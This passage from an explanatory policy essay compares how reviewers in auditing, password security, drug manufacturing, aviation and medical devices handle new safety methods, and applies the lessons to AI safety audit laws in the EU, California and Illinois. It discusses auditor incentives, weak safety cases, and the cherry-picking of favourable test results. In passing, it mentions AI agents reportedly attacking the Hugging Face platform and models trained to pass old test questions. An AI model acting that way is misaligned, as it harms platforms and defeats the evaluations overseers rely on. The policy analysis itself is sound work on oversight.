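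A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign companies listed in the United States. Some had auditors the PCAOB could inspect, while others had auditors in countries whose governments refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection reported more serious weaknesses in internal controls and gave more warnings that a client might fail, and their clients showed less sign of manipulating their profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. The auditors may again have given more warnings to protect themselves, but that would not easily explain why their clients showed less sign of manipulating profits.

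These studies and the experiments on analytics can both be right. Imagine that the established procedure finds 60% of errors when auditors do it properly and 20% when they rush. If half of them rush, the average is 40%. If inspection makes everyone do the job properly, the average rises to 60%. If inspection also prevents a switch to a new procedure that finds 70%, auditors find ten percentage points less than they would have with the new procedure, but still 20 points more than before inspection. For AI safety work, the benefit of inspection will likewise depend on how many teams currently skip or rush the tests they claim to run.

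Regulators can keep more of that benefit by clarifying how auditors may use new methods. In June 2024, the PCAOB amended its standards on technology-assisted analysis, its term for procedures that use software to analyse electronic information. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. They specify how auditors must check that electronic information is reliable. Under the amended standards, auditors who use software to select items for investigation should also consider whether those items point to errors in the accounts or weak controls. A procedure that serves several purposes must achieve each of them.

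This gives inspectors more to check than whether the auditor chose old or new tools, and it may reduce the uncertainty that the Norwegian firms described. But the amendments don't require anyone to use analytics, and they leave auditors a lot of discretion over how many of those 3,000 flagged invoices to investigate. They also took effect too late to explain the findings of the adoption studies.

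In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on AI in audits, with an example of how a firm might introduce an AI tool and advice on what to document. Alongside it, the FRC published a review of how the six largest firms approved new tools. The firms had procedures for certifying a tool before auditors could use it, but they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. They could show an inspector that a tool had been approved, but had much less evidence about whether it helped auditors find errors.

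## How new safety methods fare in other regulated industries

Reviewers also influence how organisations protect passwords, make medicines, write aircraft software and develop medical devices. In all four fields, new methods or products spread slowly or faced longer reviews, but reviewers were only partly responsible.

| Field | Established approach | Novel approach | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Change them on a schedule | Change them only after signs of theft | Half of 135 colleges still required or recommended scheduled changes eight years after official advice changed |
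| Medicines | Test a few tablets from each finished batch | Measure quality throughout production | 11 years from the US regulator's guidance to its first approval of a new drug from a continuous production line |
| Aircraft software | Run the program on chosen inputs | Prove mathematically that it meets a requirement | 19 years from the industry standard's early mention of proof to detailed rules for using it |
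| Medical devices | Follow a type of device already on sale | Introduce the first of its type | 7.2 months of extra review |

These delays measure different things, so they don't show which industry was slowest.

### Forced password changes

For years, many organisations made staff change their passwords every few months so that a stolen password would work only until the next change. But people who have to keep changing a password often make a small edit, such as replacing a 1 at the end with a 2. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) describes research from 2010 in which software used old passwords to guess new ones. The software guessed 41% of the new passwords in an offline attack, where nothing limits the number of guesses, and 17% in an online attack, where a login page limits the number.

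Thieves also tend to use stolen passwords before the next change. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which attackers used half of the stolen login details within 12 hours. If an organisation changes passwords every 90 days and thefts happen at random times, the chance of a change within 12 hours of a theft is about 0.6% (0.5 ÷ 90).

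The evidence that forced changes make passwords weaker is more mixed. A 2018 survey found that people's new passwords were usually about as strong as their old ones. The main case against forced changes is therefore that they take a lot of time and protect very little. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre recommends against them and wants administrators to consider better ways of detecting unauthorised use.

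The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended regular password changes until 2017, when it advised organisations to require a change only if there was evidence that someone had compromised the password. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibit organisations that follow them from requiring regular changes.

Apthorpe and colleagues checked the published policies of 135 US and Canadian colleges, finishing in May 2025. They found that 27% required regular password changes for everyone, 10% required them for some users and 13% recommended them. One college published an explanation of why it was introducing password changes although they were no longer best practice. It said it was respecting the spirit of the advice by choosing an interval longer than 90 days but shorter than "never".

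The same colleges were much better at adopting a new protection that the 2017 guidelines had also promoted. For example, 70% required everyone to use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone. Adding a protection may be easier to defend than removing one. If a thief breaks in after an IT manager ends scheduled password changes, people may blame the manager, even if a scheduled change would not have kept the thief out.

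Apthorpe and colleagues doubt that incentives fully explain why colleges kept forced password changes, because dropping them would save users and IT staff time. They suspect that expert knowledge is slow to reach the people who set policy. That is plausible, but they consider the time saved but not the risk of blame.

The surveys by Gerlitz and colleagues give more direct evidence about motives. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security stopped recommending regular password changes in early 2020. The researchers recruited companies through the agency's newsletter and compared their answers with a survey from 2019. The share that mentioned forced changes when describing their password policy fell from 72.2% in 2019 to 35.0% in 2023. When the researchers asked about forced changes directly in 2023, the figure was 45%, so the earlier surveys probably missed some companies that required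 them. Companies that don't read the newsletter may have dropped the practice more slowly.

In 2023, 36 respondents explained why their companies still forced changes. Seventeen said it was for security. Twelve said it was required, five by official rules, four by their chief executive or internal policy, and three by their customers. Another respondent, whose company was dropping forced changes, wrote, "The auditor still has to be convinced." Outside review therefore did cause delay, but less often than the belief that forced changes worked.

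Some companies also had a legitimate reason to keep regular password changes. The German agency wanted companies to detect stolen passwords by other means, but allowed them to consider regular changes if they could not. Of the 66 respondents who described their checks, 25 had no technical means of detection, often because they lacked time, money or staff.

Habit and outdated advice mattered in the United States as well. In *Investigating the Password Policy Practices of Website Administrators*, Sahin, Al Roomi and colleagues interviewed 11 administrators, seven of whom still forced users to change their passwords periodically. Six called it standard practice. One had followed an old version of NIST's guidelines despite thinking that frequent changes might lead people to choose poor passwords. That decision looks defensive, but the administrator may not have known that NIST had updated its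 guidelines.

Reviewers do not all accept a new method at the same time. ISACA's *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, from an association whose members include IT auditors, says the effort of forced password changes most likely outweighs the benefit. Yet SANS, a security training organisation, advises companies that drop them to document their reasons, with the payment card industry's security standard in mind. A company that accepts card payments could therefore satisfy one reviewer by dropping forced changes and still have to justify the decision to another.

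### Continuous measurement in drug factories

Drug companies traditionally make tablets in batches and test a small sample at the end. A standard US test for correct dose starts with ten tablets. If 1% of a batch had the wrong dose, ten random tablets would include a bad one only about 10% of the time. Continuous measurement uses sensors on the production line, such as instruments that shine near-infrared light on the powder, so staff can correct a problem before it spoils the batch.

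Food companies and oil refineries already used similar sensors, so there was good evidence that the technology worked. It was harder to show how much patients would benefit, because faulty tablets were already uncommon.

In 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance encouraging drug companies to use continuous measurement. The agency acknowledged that companies had been hesitant, often citing regulatory uncertainty as a reason. It did not approve the first new drug from a continuous production line, Vertex's cystic fibrosis treatment Orkambi, until 2015.

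Companies had some reason to worry, because pass marks designed for small samples can penalise companies for testing more thoroughly. The usual dose test examined at most 30 tablets, and the batch failed if even one was far outside the limits. If one tablet in 5,000 is that far out, a test of 30 will find one about 0.6% of the time, while a sensor that checks 5,000 will find at least one 63% of the time. Under the old pass mark, a company that bought the sensor would go from failing almost no batches to failing most of them, even though its tablets had not changed.

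The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, added separate criteria for large samples. AI auditors may also need separate criteria for large numbers of tests. A team that tries 50,000 attacks on a model is much more likely to find one that works than a team that tries 50, so requiring zero successful attacks to pass would reward teams for testing less.

Cost and regulation are hard to separate in this case. Companies had already paid for their old equipment, and a company that sells a drug in many countries may need several regulators to accept a change before it can stop using the old test everywhere. The company pays for this process even if every regulator likes the new method.

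In an audit published in 2022, FDA staff found that the median approval time for drugs from continuous production lines was about three months shorter than for comparable drugs made in batches. The audit covered few applications, and companies may have submitted only their strongest. Even so, it suggests that some companies' fears of slower approval were unfounded.

### Mathematical proof of aircraft software

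Engineers usually test aircraft software by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results, but they can't try every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need 585 years to finish. A mathematical proof can cover all of them by showing that the program's logic always satisfies a stated requirement.

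The theory behind formal proof is very strong, but proving that software meets its requirements doesn't show that the requirements are right. In 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw after its software delayed some of the braking. As its designers intended, the software held back that braking until it detected signs that the aircraft had landed properly. The fault was in the requirements, so a proof that the code met them would not have revealed it.

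The main aviation software standard, DO-178B, mentioned proof as an alternative method in 1992. A company could use it if it persuaded certifiers that the proof achieved the standard's objectives. This is an equivalence clause, a rule that accepts another method shown to do at least as well as the named one. In 2011, a supplement called DO-333 set out which objectives a proof could meet and what evidence certifiers should expect. Engineers have to show, for example, that their analysis never declares a false property true. They still have to run some tests on the aircraft's hardware, because a proof about the code can't show that the hardware behaves as they assumed.

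Airbus replaced some tests of small software components with proofs when developing the A380, so certifiers were willing to accept the method at least a few years before DO-333 set detailed rules for it. But Airbus had specialists who could make the case for the method, and a smaller company might have found it too expensive to do the same.

Since 2011, certifiers' attitudes have been a weaker explanation for slow adoption. In a 2013 study of the US aerospace industry, Davis and colleagues found that people also blamed inadequate tools and a lack of training. Companies that already have test equipment and experienced testers save little from a proof unless it lets them drop some tests.

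### First-of-a-kind medical devices

Medical devices provide the best measurement of how long review takes when nobody has agreed on the evidence. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied FDA approvals of high-risk devices, such as heart stents and breast implants. The first device of its type spent 34% longer in review than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. This implies that review took about 28 months for the first device and 21 for a later one.

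Stern roughly estimates that the delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) found that the main clinical trials of 27 innovative devices lasted a median of three years. The extra review time is therefore significant, but much shorter than the trial a company may have to run anyway.

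Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technologically novel a device was, which suggests that pioneers don't take longer simply because the regulator needs to understand an unfamiliar technology. According to *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, a Smith School of Business summary of an earlier version of the research, the main problem was uncertainty about evidence. Companies didn't know what data to submit, and the FDA didn't know how to assess the different kinds of studies it received.

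The same summary reports that after the FDA published guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Some of this improvement might have happened without the guidance, because regulators tend to write guidance once they understand a type of device, and that understanding could speed up reviews by itself.

The delay may also affect who innovates. The share of firms short of money was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. A follower benefits from answers that the pioneer has already paid for, so a small firm may do better by waiting. An AI company with three safety engineers might similarly wait for a larger competitor to persuade the auditors to accept a new test.

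Review times don't measure how many devices companies never developed. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) comes closer by examining device types for which the FDA relaxed its rules alongside types for which it didn't. The quantity and quality of new technologies rose in the affected types, especially among small and inexperienced firms. This is consistent with Galasso and Luo's finding that weaker liability reduced device patents, because relaxing a review lowers the cost of trying something new but leaves the penalty for failure in place.

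The evidence from Europe is less direct. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that until recently the claim that slow approvals reduced innovation there rested largely on companies' own reports. Two studies from 2026 add an economic model and a survey of manufacturers, but the model's results depend on its assumptions and the survey is also self-reported.

A demanding review is not necessarily too demanding. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared US and European testing requirements for medical devices and estimated the combined benefit to patients and companies. They could not distinguish US policy from the best policy in their model, and found that Europe could benefit from more testing. A regulator can therefore require about the right amount of evidence and still waste months by not specifying which evidence it wants.

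### When caution was right

Bioresorbable stents show why a reviewer might want to wait. A stent is a small tube that holds open a blocked artery. Conventional metal stents stay in the body permanently, but bioresorbable ones were meant to dissolve after use. Abbott's version, Absorb, received European approval in 2011. The FDA did not approve it until 2016, after a trial of about 2,000 patients found that it was not unacceptably worse than a metal stent after one year.

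Longer studies were much less encouraging. In a Dutch trial published in 2017, 3.5% of patients with Absorb developed a blood clot in the stent within two years, compared with 0.9% of those with a metal stent. Abbott stopped selling Absorb later that year.

The FDA's slower approval spared some American patients, but its review did not catch the problem, which became clear only with longer follow-up. A new AI safety test could similarly look good for a year because attackers have not yet learned to get around it.

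The American Heart Association mentions these stents alongside a case where waiting harmed patients. Doctors in most of Europe could replace heart valves through a thin tube, without open-heart surgery, before American doctors could. The procedure turned out to save lives, and many American patients might have been eligible for it earlier. The same caution delayed both products, and nobody knew in advance which delay would prove worthwhile.

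The evidence in this section has a selection problem. People write about the slow adoption of continuous measurement or mathematical proof because those methods turned out well. Suppose reviewers delay 100 new methods, 40 better than the old ones and 60 worse. If only the 40 better methods become well known, anyone who studies them will conclude that the reviewers were always wrong, when they were right 60% of the time.

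Stern's research partly avoids the bias of studying only famous successes because it covers many devices. But it measures how long the FDA took to approve devices, so it can't show how often a long review stopped a dangerous one. A fairer test would follow every new method that companies proposed in a given year, including those that reviewers rejected.

### Agreeing on evidence early

The FDA created its Emerging Technology Program in 2014 to reduce uncertainty about new ways of making drugs. Before applying for approval, a company can meet the agency's specialists, describe the technology and find out what evidence reviewers will want. The company must still meet the usual quality standards. In the cost model, the meeting reduces a, the expected cost of objections, while the company can still change its plans. The Norwegian audit regulator, by contrast, told firms that it would look at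 finished audits before forming an opinion.

The programme helped bring continuous production into ordinary use. In 2016, the FDA allowed Janssen to switch its HIV drug Prezista from batches to a continuous line, the first such change for a drug already on sale. Regulators from several countries agreed on common guidance for continuous manufacturing in 2022, so later companies had less to negotiate.

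However, a meeting about one drug does little for the next company with a similar technology. In 2021, a committee of the US National Academies recommended that the FDA expand the programme and find ways to evaluate technologies separately from individual drugs. Congress created another route in December 2022, the Advanced Manufacturing Technologies Designation Program, and the FDA published final guidance on it about two years later. The developer of a manufacturing technology can seek recognition for it, and drug companies can then refer to the developer's data with its permission. It is too early to know how much this will speed up adoption.

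Medical device companies have similar options. *From "academic success" to "commercial success"* lists special routes for innovative devices in the United States, China, Japan and Australia. Several of these routes accept preliminary clinical data at the start, which makes applying easier but leaves more questions unanswered.

For an AI safety team, early engagement could mean showing the auditor its new test in the autumn and agreeing on a pass mark before the spring audit. But an auditor who helped design the test may be reluctant to admit later that it doesn't work, so someone else should probably judge the results.

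### Running both methods

A company can also use the new method alongside the old one until it knows how they compare. In its 2004 guidance, the FDA told drug companies that its inspectors did not generally intend to examine data from an experimental sensor on an existing production line, and would judge the drugs by the approved tests. Without that assurance, a company might have avoided installing the sensor for fear that it would reveal a problem.

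A drawback of the assurance is that the experimental data might contain a warning that the approved test misses. An AI auditor could offer narrower protection. Developers would have to report and fix any serious fault the new test finds, but they wouldn't be punished for having used the old test in good faith.

Running both methods also tempts a company to report whichever result it prefers. Under European medicines rules, a company approved to release drugs using measurements from the production line can't release a batch that fails those measurements by pointing to a good result from the old laboratory test. A safety team could likewise agree beforehand that a failure on either test will delay the model's release.

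The other difficulty is deciding when to stop using the old method. Auditors who use analytics alongside their traditional procedures have to do both sets of work, and a team with only ten days can't do that for every model. It could instead run both tests on a smaller model with 20 planted faults. Suppose the old test finds 12 and the new test finds 16, with ten found by both. The new test has found six faults that the old one missed, but the old test has found two that the new one missed. If those two are dangerous, the team should add a check for them before it stops using the old test.

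## What AI audit rules accept as adequate

A safety team that has compared its two tests on planted faults still has to persuade the auditor to accept the result. What the auditor can accept depends partly on the rules that govern the audit. Most of the new AI rules require developers to have a safety process and follow it, but hardly any specify a particular test. As of autumn 2026, no American state required audits of frontier developers, though Illinois will from 2028.

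| Rule | Main yardstick | Outside review | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | State of the art | Outside evaluation of many models under the Code | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own framework | None required | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's own framework | None required | From January 2027 |
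| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer's own framework | Annual audit | From January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Metrics that auditors propose | Voluntary | From January 2027 |
| California's AB 1405 | Standards for auditors, not developers | Auditors must register | Ban on unregistered auditors from January 2029 |
| White House accord | The company's own controls | Outside auditor, by voluntary agreement | Signed September 2026 |

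### Which yardstick the reviewer uses

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one core template. Under it, the developer largely decides which test counts as adequate. If its framework promises an older test, the team must run that test or get the framework changed.

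These frameworks must also describe how the developer approaches "industry-consensus best practices". Describing an approach is a weaker duty than following the practices, so a developer could explain that it uses the common tests for most risks and its own test for computer attacks. But a test that only one company runs cannot be part of a consensus, and a cautious auditor may treat it as a gap. The requirement is then close to a standard based on what is customary in the industry. California has a way to revise its law as practice changes, because SB 53 directs a state department to recommend updates every year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

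The EU AI Act is more demanding. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These two requirements can conflict, because the best available test may be too new to have been standardised. The safety and security chapter of the Act's voluntary Code of Practice emphasises the second requirement. It commits signatories to evaluations that are at least state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice. A developer that keeps using an outdated test because everyone else does could therefore fall short of that commitment.

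None of these rules relies mainly on results. The mid-2026 version of California's SB 813 came closest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes "advanced safety standards", which would have applied to systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". Independent experts could have submitted their own standards for the state to evaluate, which would have given an engineer with a better test a way to get it recognised. Legislators removed both the advanced standards and the expert submissions before the bill passed.

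The White House accord barely defines what is adequate, so each company and its auditor will have to agree on a standard. Whether the safety team can use its new test will depend mostly on which auditor the company hires.

### One new test in Illinois and Europe

An example shows how these yardsticks differ. Suppose a company has committed in its framework to run the old set of questions before each release and hold back any model that fails. The team wants to run its automated attacks instead. It is 2028, so the Illinois duties apply in full, and the company has also signed the EU Code.

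The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes it fairly easy for a company to replace one safety test with another. A company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the auditor then checks the company against the new version. The Act doesn't require the justification to show that the new test finds as many faults as the old one, and the auditor's main job is to assess compliance, not to choose between tests.

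If the team switches tests without changing the framework, the auditor must report any material deviation, explain the reason for it and recommend improvements. She can still conclude that the company "substantially complied". Unlike the form in the opening example, her report can therefore include a good reason for the switch. However, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the Act makes no exception for deviations that improve safety. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it, so a sensible Attorney General might seek a very small penalty for such a deviation. But a company lawyer would probably tell the team to run the old test until the company had amended the framework.

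A company can avoid this problem by writing a vague framework. If the company promises only "appropriate tests of cyber capability", the team can switch tests without deviating from the framework. But a framework that permits any test gives the auditor very little to check, which is how compliance reviews turn into box-ticking. A better framework might commit the company to using whichever test finds more planted faults and publishing the comparison.

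In Europe, the team would need more evidence. Under the Code, evaluations should be scientifically rigorous and reproducible. One of its recitals adds that alternative methods should count as advancing the state of the art if they are more efficient and developers can demonstrate "equal or superior" outcomes. This works much like an equivalence clause, although a recital guides interpretation of the Code and doesn't create a separate commitment. A developer that doesn't sign the Code can still comply with the Act by showing the European Commission that it has used adequate alternative means.

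The rules don't specify how much evidence would be enough. In the earlier example with 20 planted faults, six turned up only on the new test and two only on the old one. If the tests were equally good, each of those eight faults would be equally likely to turn up on either test, and a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen about 29% of the time. An official could reasonably say that the comparison hadn't shown the new test to be better. With 50 planted faults and the same proportions, the split would be 15 to five, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. If the rules specified which of these results was good enough, the team would know how many faults to plant.

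So the team could switch more easily in Illinois, but it would have less reason to, because it can safely keep using the old test as long as that test is the one promised in its framework. In Europe, using the old test becomes risky once the field has moved on from it, which is like raising the penalty for the established method in the cost model. This pressure to switch only works if officials can tell when a test is out of date.

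The European advantage could also reverse. Under the Act, a developer that follows a European harmonised standard (one that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request) gets a presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers. Signing the Code doesn't bring this presumption. If a harmonised standard named the old test, a team that ran the new one instead would have to prove that it had met those duties. Standards bodies could avoid this problem by specifying how to compare tests instead of naming one.

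Illinois also has an equivalence clause, but it covers only federal rules. The state must designate federal rules that are substantially equivalent to its own, including on audits, and a developer that complies with them will count as complying with the Illinois Act to the same extent. This could save a company from doing its paperwork twice, but it doesn't help a team get a new test accepted.

### Protection in court

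A safe harbour could reduce the penalty for trying a new method, if it covers such methods. According to Pillsbury, SB 813 as introduced in 2025 offered legal protection to developers certified by a private organisation. Developers would have needed to meet that organisation's standards, so the protection would have helped most those whose methods the organisation already recognised.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the final text treats an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but finds the exact meaning unclear. Hurwitz and Lu found that American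 judges already tend to treat compliance with a standard this way, so the clause may change less than developers hope.

SB 813 also doesn't require anyone to have an audit, and it says that failing to comply with one of its standards doesn't create liability by itself. If no recognised standard covered a developer's unfamiliar test, the developer would lose a useful piece of evidence, but that is a much smaller disadvantage than the one Jane faced with her new treatment for back injuries. Connecticut chose a similar compromise in a pilot scheme created in 2026, under which certification by an approved organisation will help a company in court without shielding it completely.

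A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), proposed a far broader safe harbour. The version a senator introduced in February would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would treat old and new methods equally, but in the cost model it could still favour the old one. If the penalty for failure falls to zero for both, only the reviewer's objections remain, which add 0 for the established method and 0.1 for the novel one, so the developer has no selfish reason to choose a better test.

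The audit law that Illinois did enact has no such shield. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Its duties add to those in other laws, and it leaves existing legal remedies in place. A company that passes its audit in 2028 and then releases a dangerous model could still be sued for negligence.

### Auditors have reviewers too

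An AI auditor also takes a risk when she accepts an unfamiliar test, because people will ask why she accepted it if it misses something terrible. Illinois requires her to describe her methodology in a report that the lead auditor signs, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. She must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards, but AI auditors have had little time to develop any, so an auditor may borrow from accounting to have a written standard she can cite.

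Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors more freedom than this, letting them define their own metrics and criteria instead of only checking the approaches a company has selected. Auditors would still follow a standard process so that readers could compare their reports, and they would protect their criteria from developers who might train a model to meet them. Brundage and colleagues also warn that AI auditing could become a checkbox exercise or fall behind the industry.

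Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level one, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level two, she has more access to confidential information and sees more of the company, so she can depend less on its statements. At level four, she could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one for frontier AI generally and level two soon for the leading companies, and say that nobody can yet audit at levels three and four.

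These levels affect which methods an auditor can accept, because an unfamiliar method is easier to defend when she can check it herself. At level one, she may see the score from the new test but not enough of the model or the test to judge what the score means. With better access, she could run her own attacks on the model and see whether the new test had predicted the results.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors comply with established best practices. That condition could undermine the freedom to choose metrics. Suppose an auditor misses a serious fault in 4% of audits with an established metric and in 2% with a new one. If her penalty for each miss is 10 and nobody objects to either metric beforehand, her expected penalty per audit is 0.4 with the established metric and 0.2 with the new one, so she uses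 the new one. If a safe harbour then protects her completely when she uses the established metric, her expected penalty with it falls to zero, and she switches back even though she will miss twice as many faults. Partial protection would have the same effect if it cut her penalty for each miss with the established metric to less than 5.

Whether this would happen depends on what counts as an established best practice. An auditor could declare conflicts of interest, protect company secrets and list her metric's known weaknesses whichever metric she used, so a safe harbour that required only practices like these needn't push her toward conventional metrics. A list of approved metrics would be much worse. But even a carefully worded safe harbour might have some of this effect, as the audit judgment rule did in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

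The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If it works like the PCAOB, it should deter lazy audits but could also discourage new methods, unless it tells auditors in advance how it will judge those methods.

California's new law SB 813 gives auditors room to develop their own methods but also reasons to keep to established ones. It creates a voluntary category of auditors called independent verification organisations, which propose their own metrics and methods when they apply to the state. However, officials must consider existing standards when deciding who qualifies, and must set up a procedure for suspending organisations that fail to follow "appropriate standards". An organisation that later changes its metrics must report the change, which is reasonable but gives it another reason not to change them.

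AB 1405 also covers ordinary AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Each auditor must give the state a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization, according to Mondaq. Audit reports must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, but an auditor can meet that requirement without evaluating the standards themselves.

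The state also has little time to work out its criteria. Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, instead of the original deadline of 1 January 2028. BSA, a software industry group, had already called the scheme premature because California has no general requirement for AI audits. Officials in a hurry may copy existing standards, which would favour established methods. But SB 813 requires them to keep revising their criteria as best practices emerge, so they could correct early mistakes.

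### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

A safety case leaves the choice of method to the team. In the opening example, the main claim might be that the new model gives no meaningful help to someone breaking into computer networks. A supporting claim might be that the team's tests would have revealed such help if it existed. The team could back this up with results from the old test, the new test or both, plus a list of the attacks each one misses. A reviewer can challenge any step, and a better test strengthens the argument even if she hasn't seen it before.

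A completed safety case can miss a serious danger. A safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft was finished in 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot duct, a danger that a competent safety case would have identified.

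Haddon-Cave described the safety case as "riddled with errors". Because the Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, the people involved assumed it was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

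So the freedom to use any method did not help, because hardly anyone was trying to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous. An AI company that has already announced a release date may have the same problem. Its staff could write a long, well-organised argument for a conclusion that nobody intends to question, and an auditor who checks only that every claim has a document attached would approve it.

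The Nimrod is only one example, so it can't show how often safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have them written by people who know the equipment. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", presumably because people who set out to describe risks are more likely to find them. An AI auditor could apply the same idea by asking a second team to write the best argument that the model is unsafe. She would also have to read both documents, unlike the Nimrod's independent adviser, who didn't read the safety case.

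### Paying auditors to look harder

An auditor may do careless work because careful work costs more and pays the same. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how governments should reward private organisations that check AI companies. It warns that paying a bounty for catching unsafe behaviour can fail because companies learn how much effort each checker makes and adjust their behaviour to match, which discourages checkers from finding better methods.

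Suppose auditors earn a bounty of 10 each time they catch a developer cutting corners, and a careful auditor spends 3 more than a lax one on better tests. Developers know which kind of auditor they face, so they behave safely when she is careful and cut corners when she is lax. The lax auditor catches them 30% of the time and earns 3 on average. The careful auditor finds nothing to report, loses 3, and eventually goes out of business, even though her tests made developers behave safely.

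Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With a payment of 10, the careful auditor now earns 7. If the government discovers every miss, the lax auditor earns 3, because she keeps her payment only when she catches the developer. This gives auditors a reason to adopt better tests, including tests that nobody has used before.

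But in this example, the careful auditor comes out ahead only if the government discovers more than about 43% of the misses (3 ÷ 7). That might be possible for faults that surface within weeks, but a weakness that could cause a disaster may stay hidden for years. The government could plant faults and see whether auditors find them, although a good auditor might then train herself to find planted faults. Also, if officials judge what an auditor should have caught by what other auditors usually catch, they will have recreated the custom standard.

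The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that verification organisations have a conflict of interest when the developers they certify select and pay them. The Illinois law and SB 813 both forbid payments that depend on the result of an audit, but a developer can still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year. Auditors may also rely on developers for resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

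The institute instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital when they judge how safe a developer is. In principle, an insurer should care only about whether a method works. If each failure leads to a $50 million claim, a test that cuts the chance of failure from 4% to 2% saves the insurer an average of $1 million per release. The insurer could share that saving with the developer through a lower premium, even if no other company uses the test.

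The insurer may not know the failure rates either, and might simply ask whether the developer runs a well-known test. If a disaster does $10 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer also has almost no financial reason to prevent the other $9.95 billion. Some insurers would apparently prefer not to cover AI risks at all, since Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude them from policies. Insurance is probably more useful for common, moderate harms than for the catastrophes that the new state laws concern.

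### When weak work passes as innovation

Giving developers more freedom to change methods also makes it easier to hide bad work. A company whose model has just failed a test may argue for a new test because the old one is outdated, and might even believe it.

The danger increases if the company can choose which result to report after seeing them all. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five tests has a 20% chance of wrongly passing it. If the tests err independently, the chance that at least one passes the model is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), so a company that runs all five and reports only the most favorable result will probably have a clean report.

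Judging a developer by its own framework offers limited protection against this. In Illinois, a developer has 30 days to publish and justify a change to its framework, so it could make the change, release the model and explain itself later. The developer also decides how strict the framework is, and Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 shows that even a prominent commitment can disappear. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption would protect many engineers who overrate their own tests.

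This worry is a good reason to ask for evidence before a developer drops an old test, but not to keep every old test by default. A company can also use an outdated test to get a clean report. A pass may reveal very little if developers have trained several generations of models to answer the old questions correctly.

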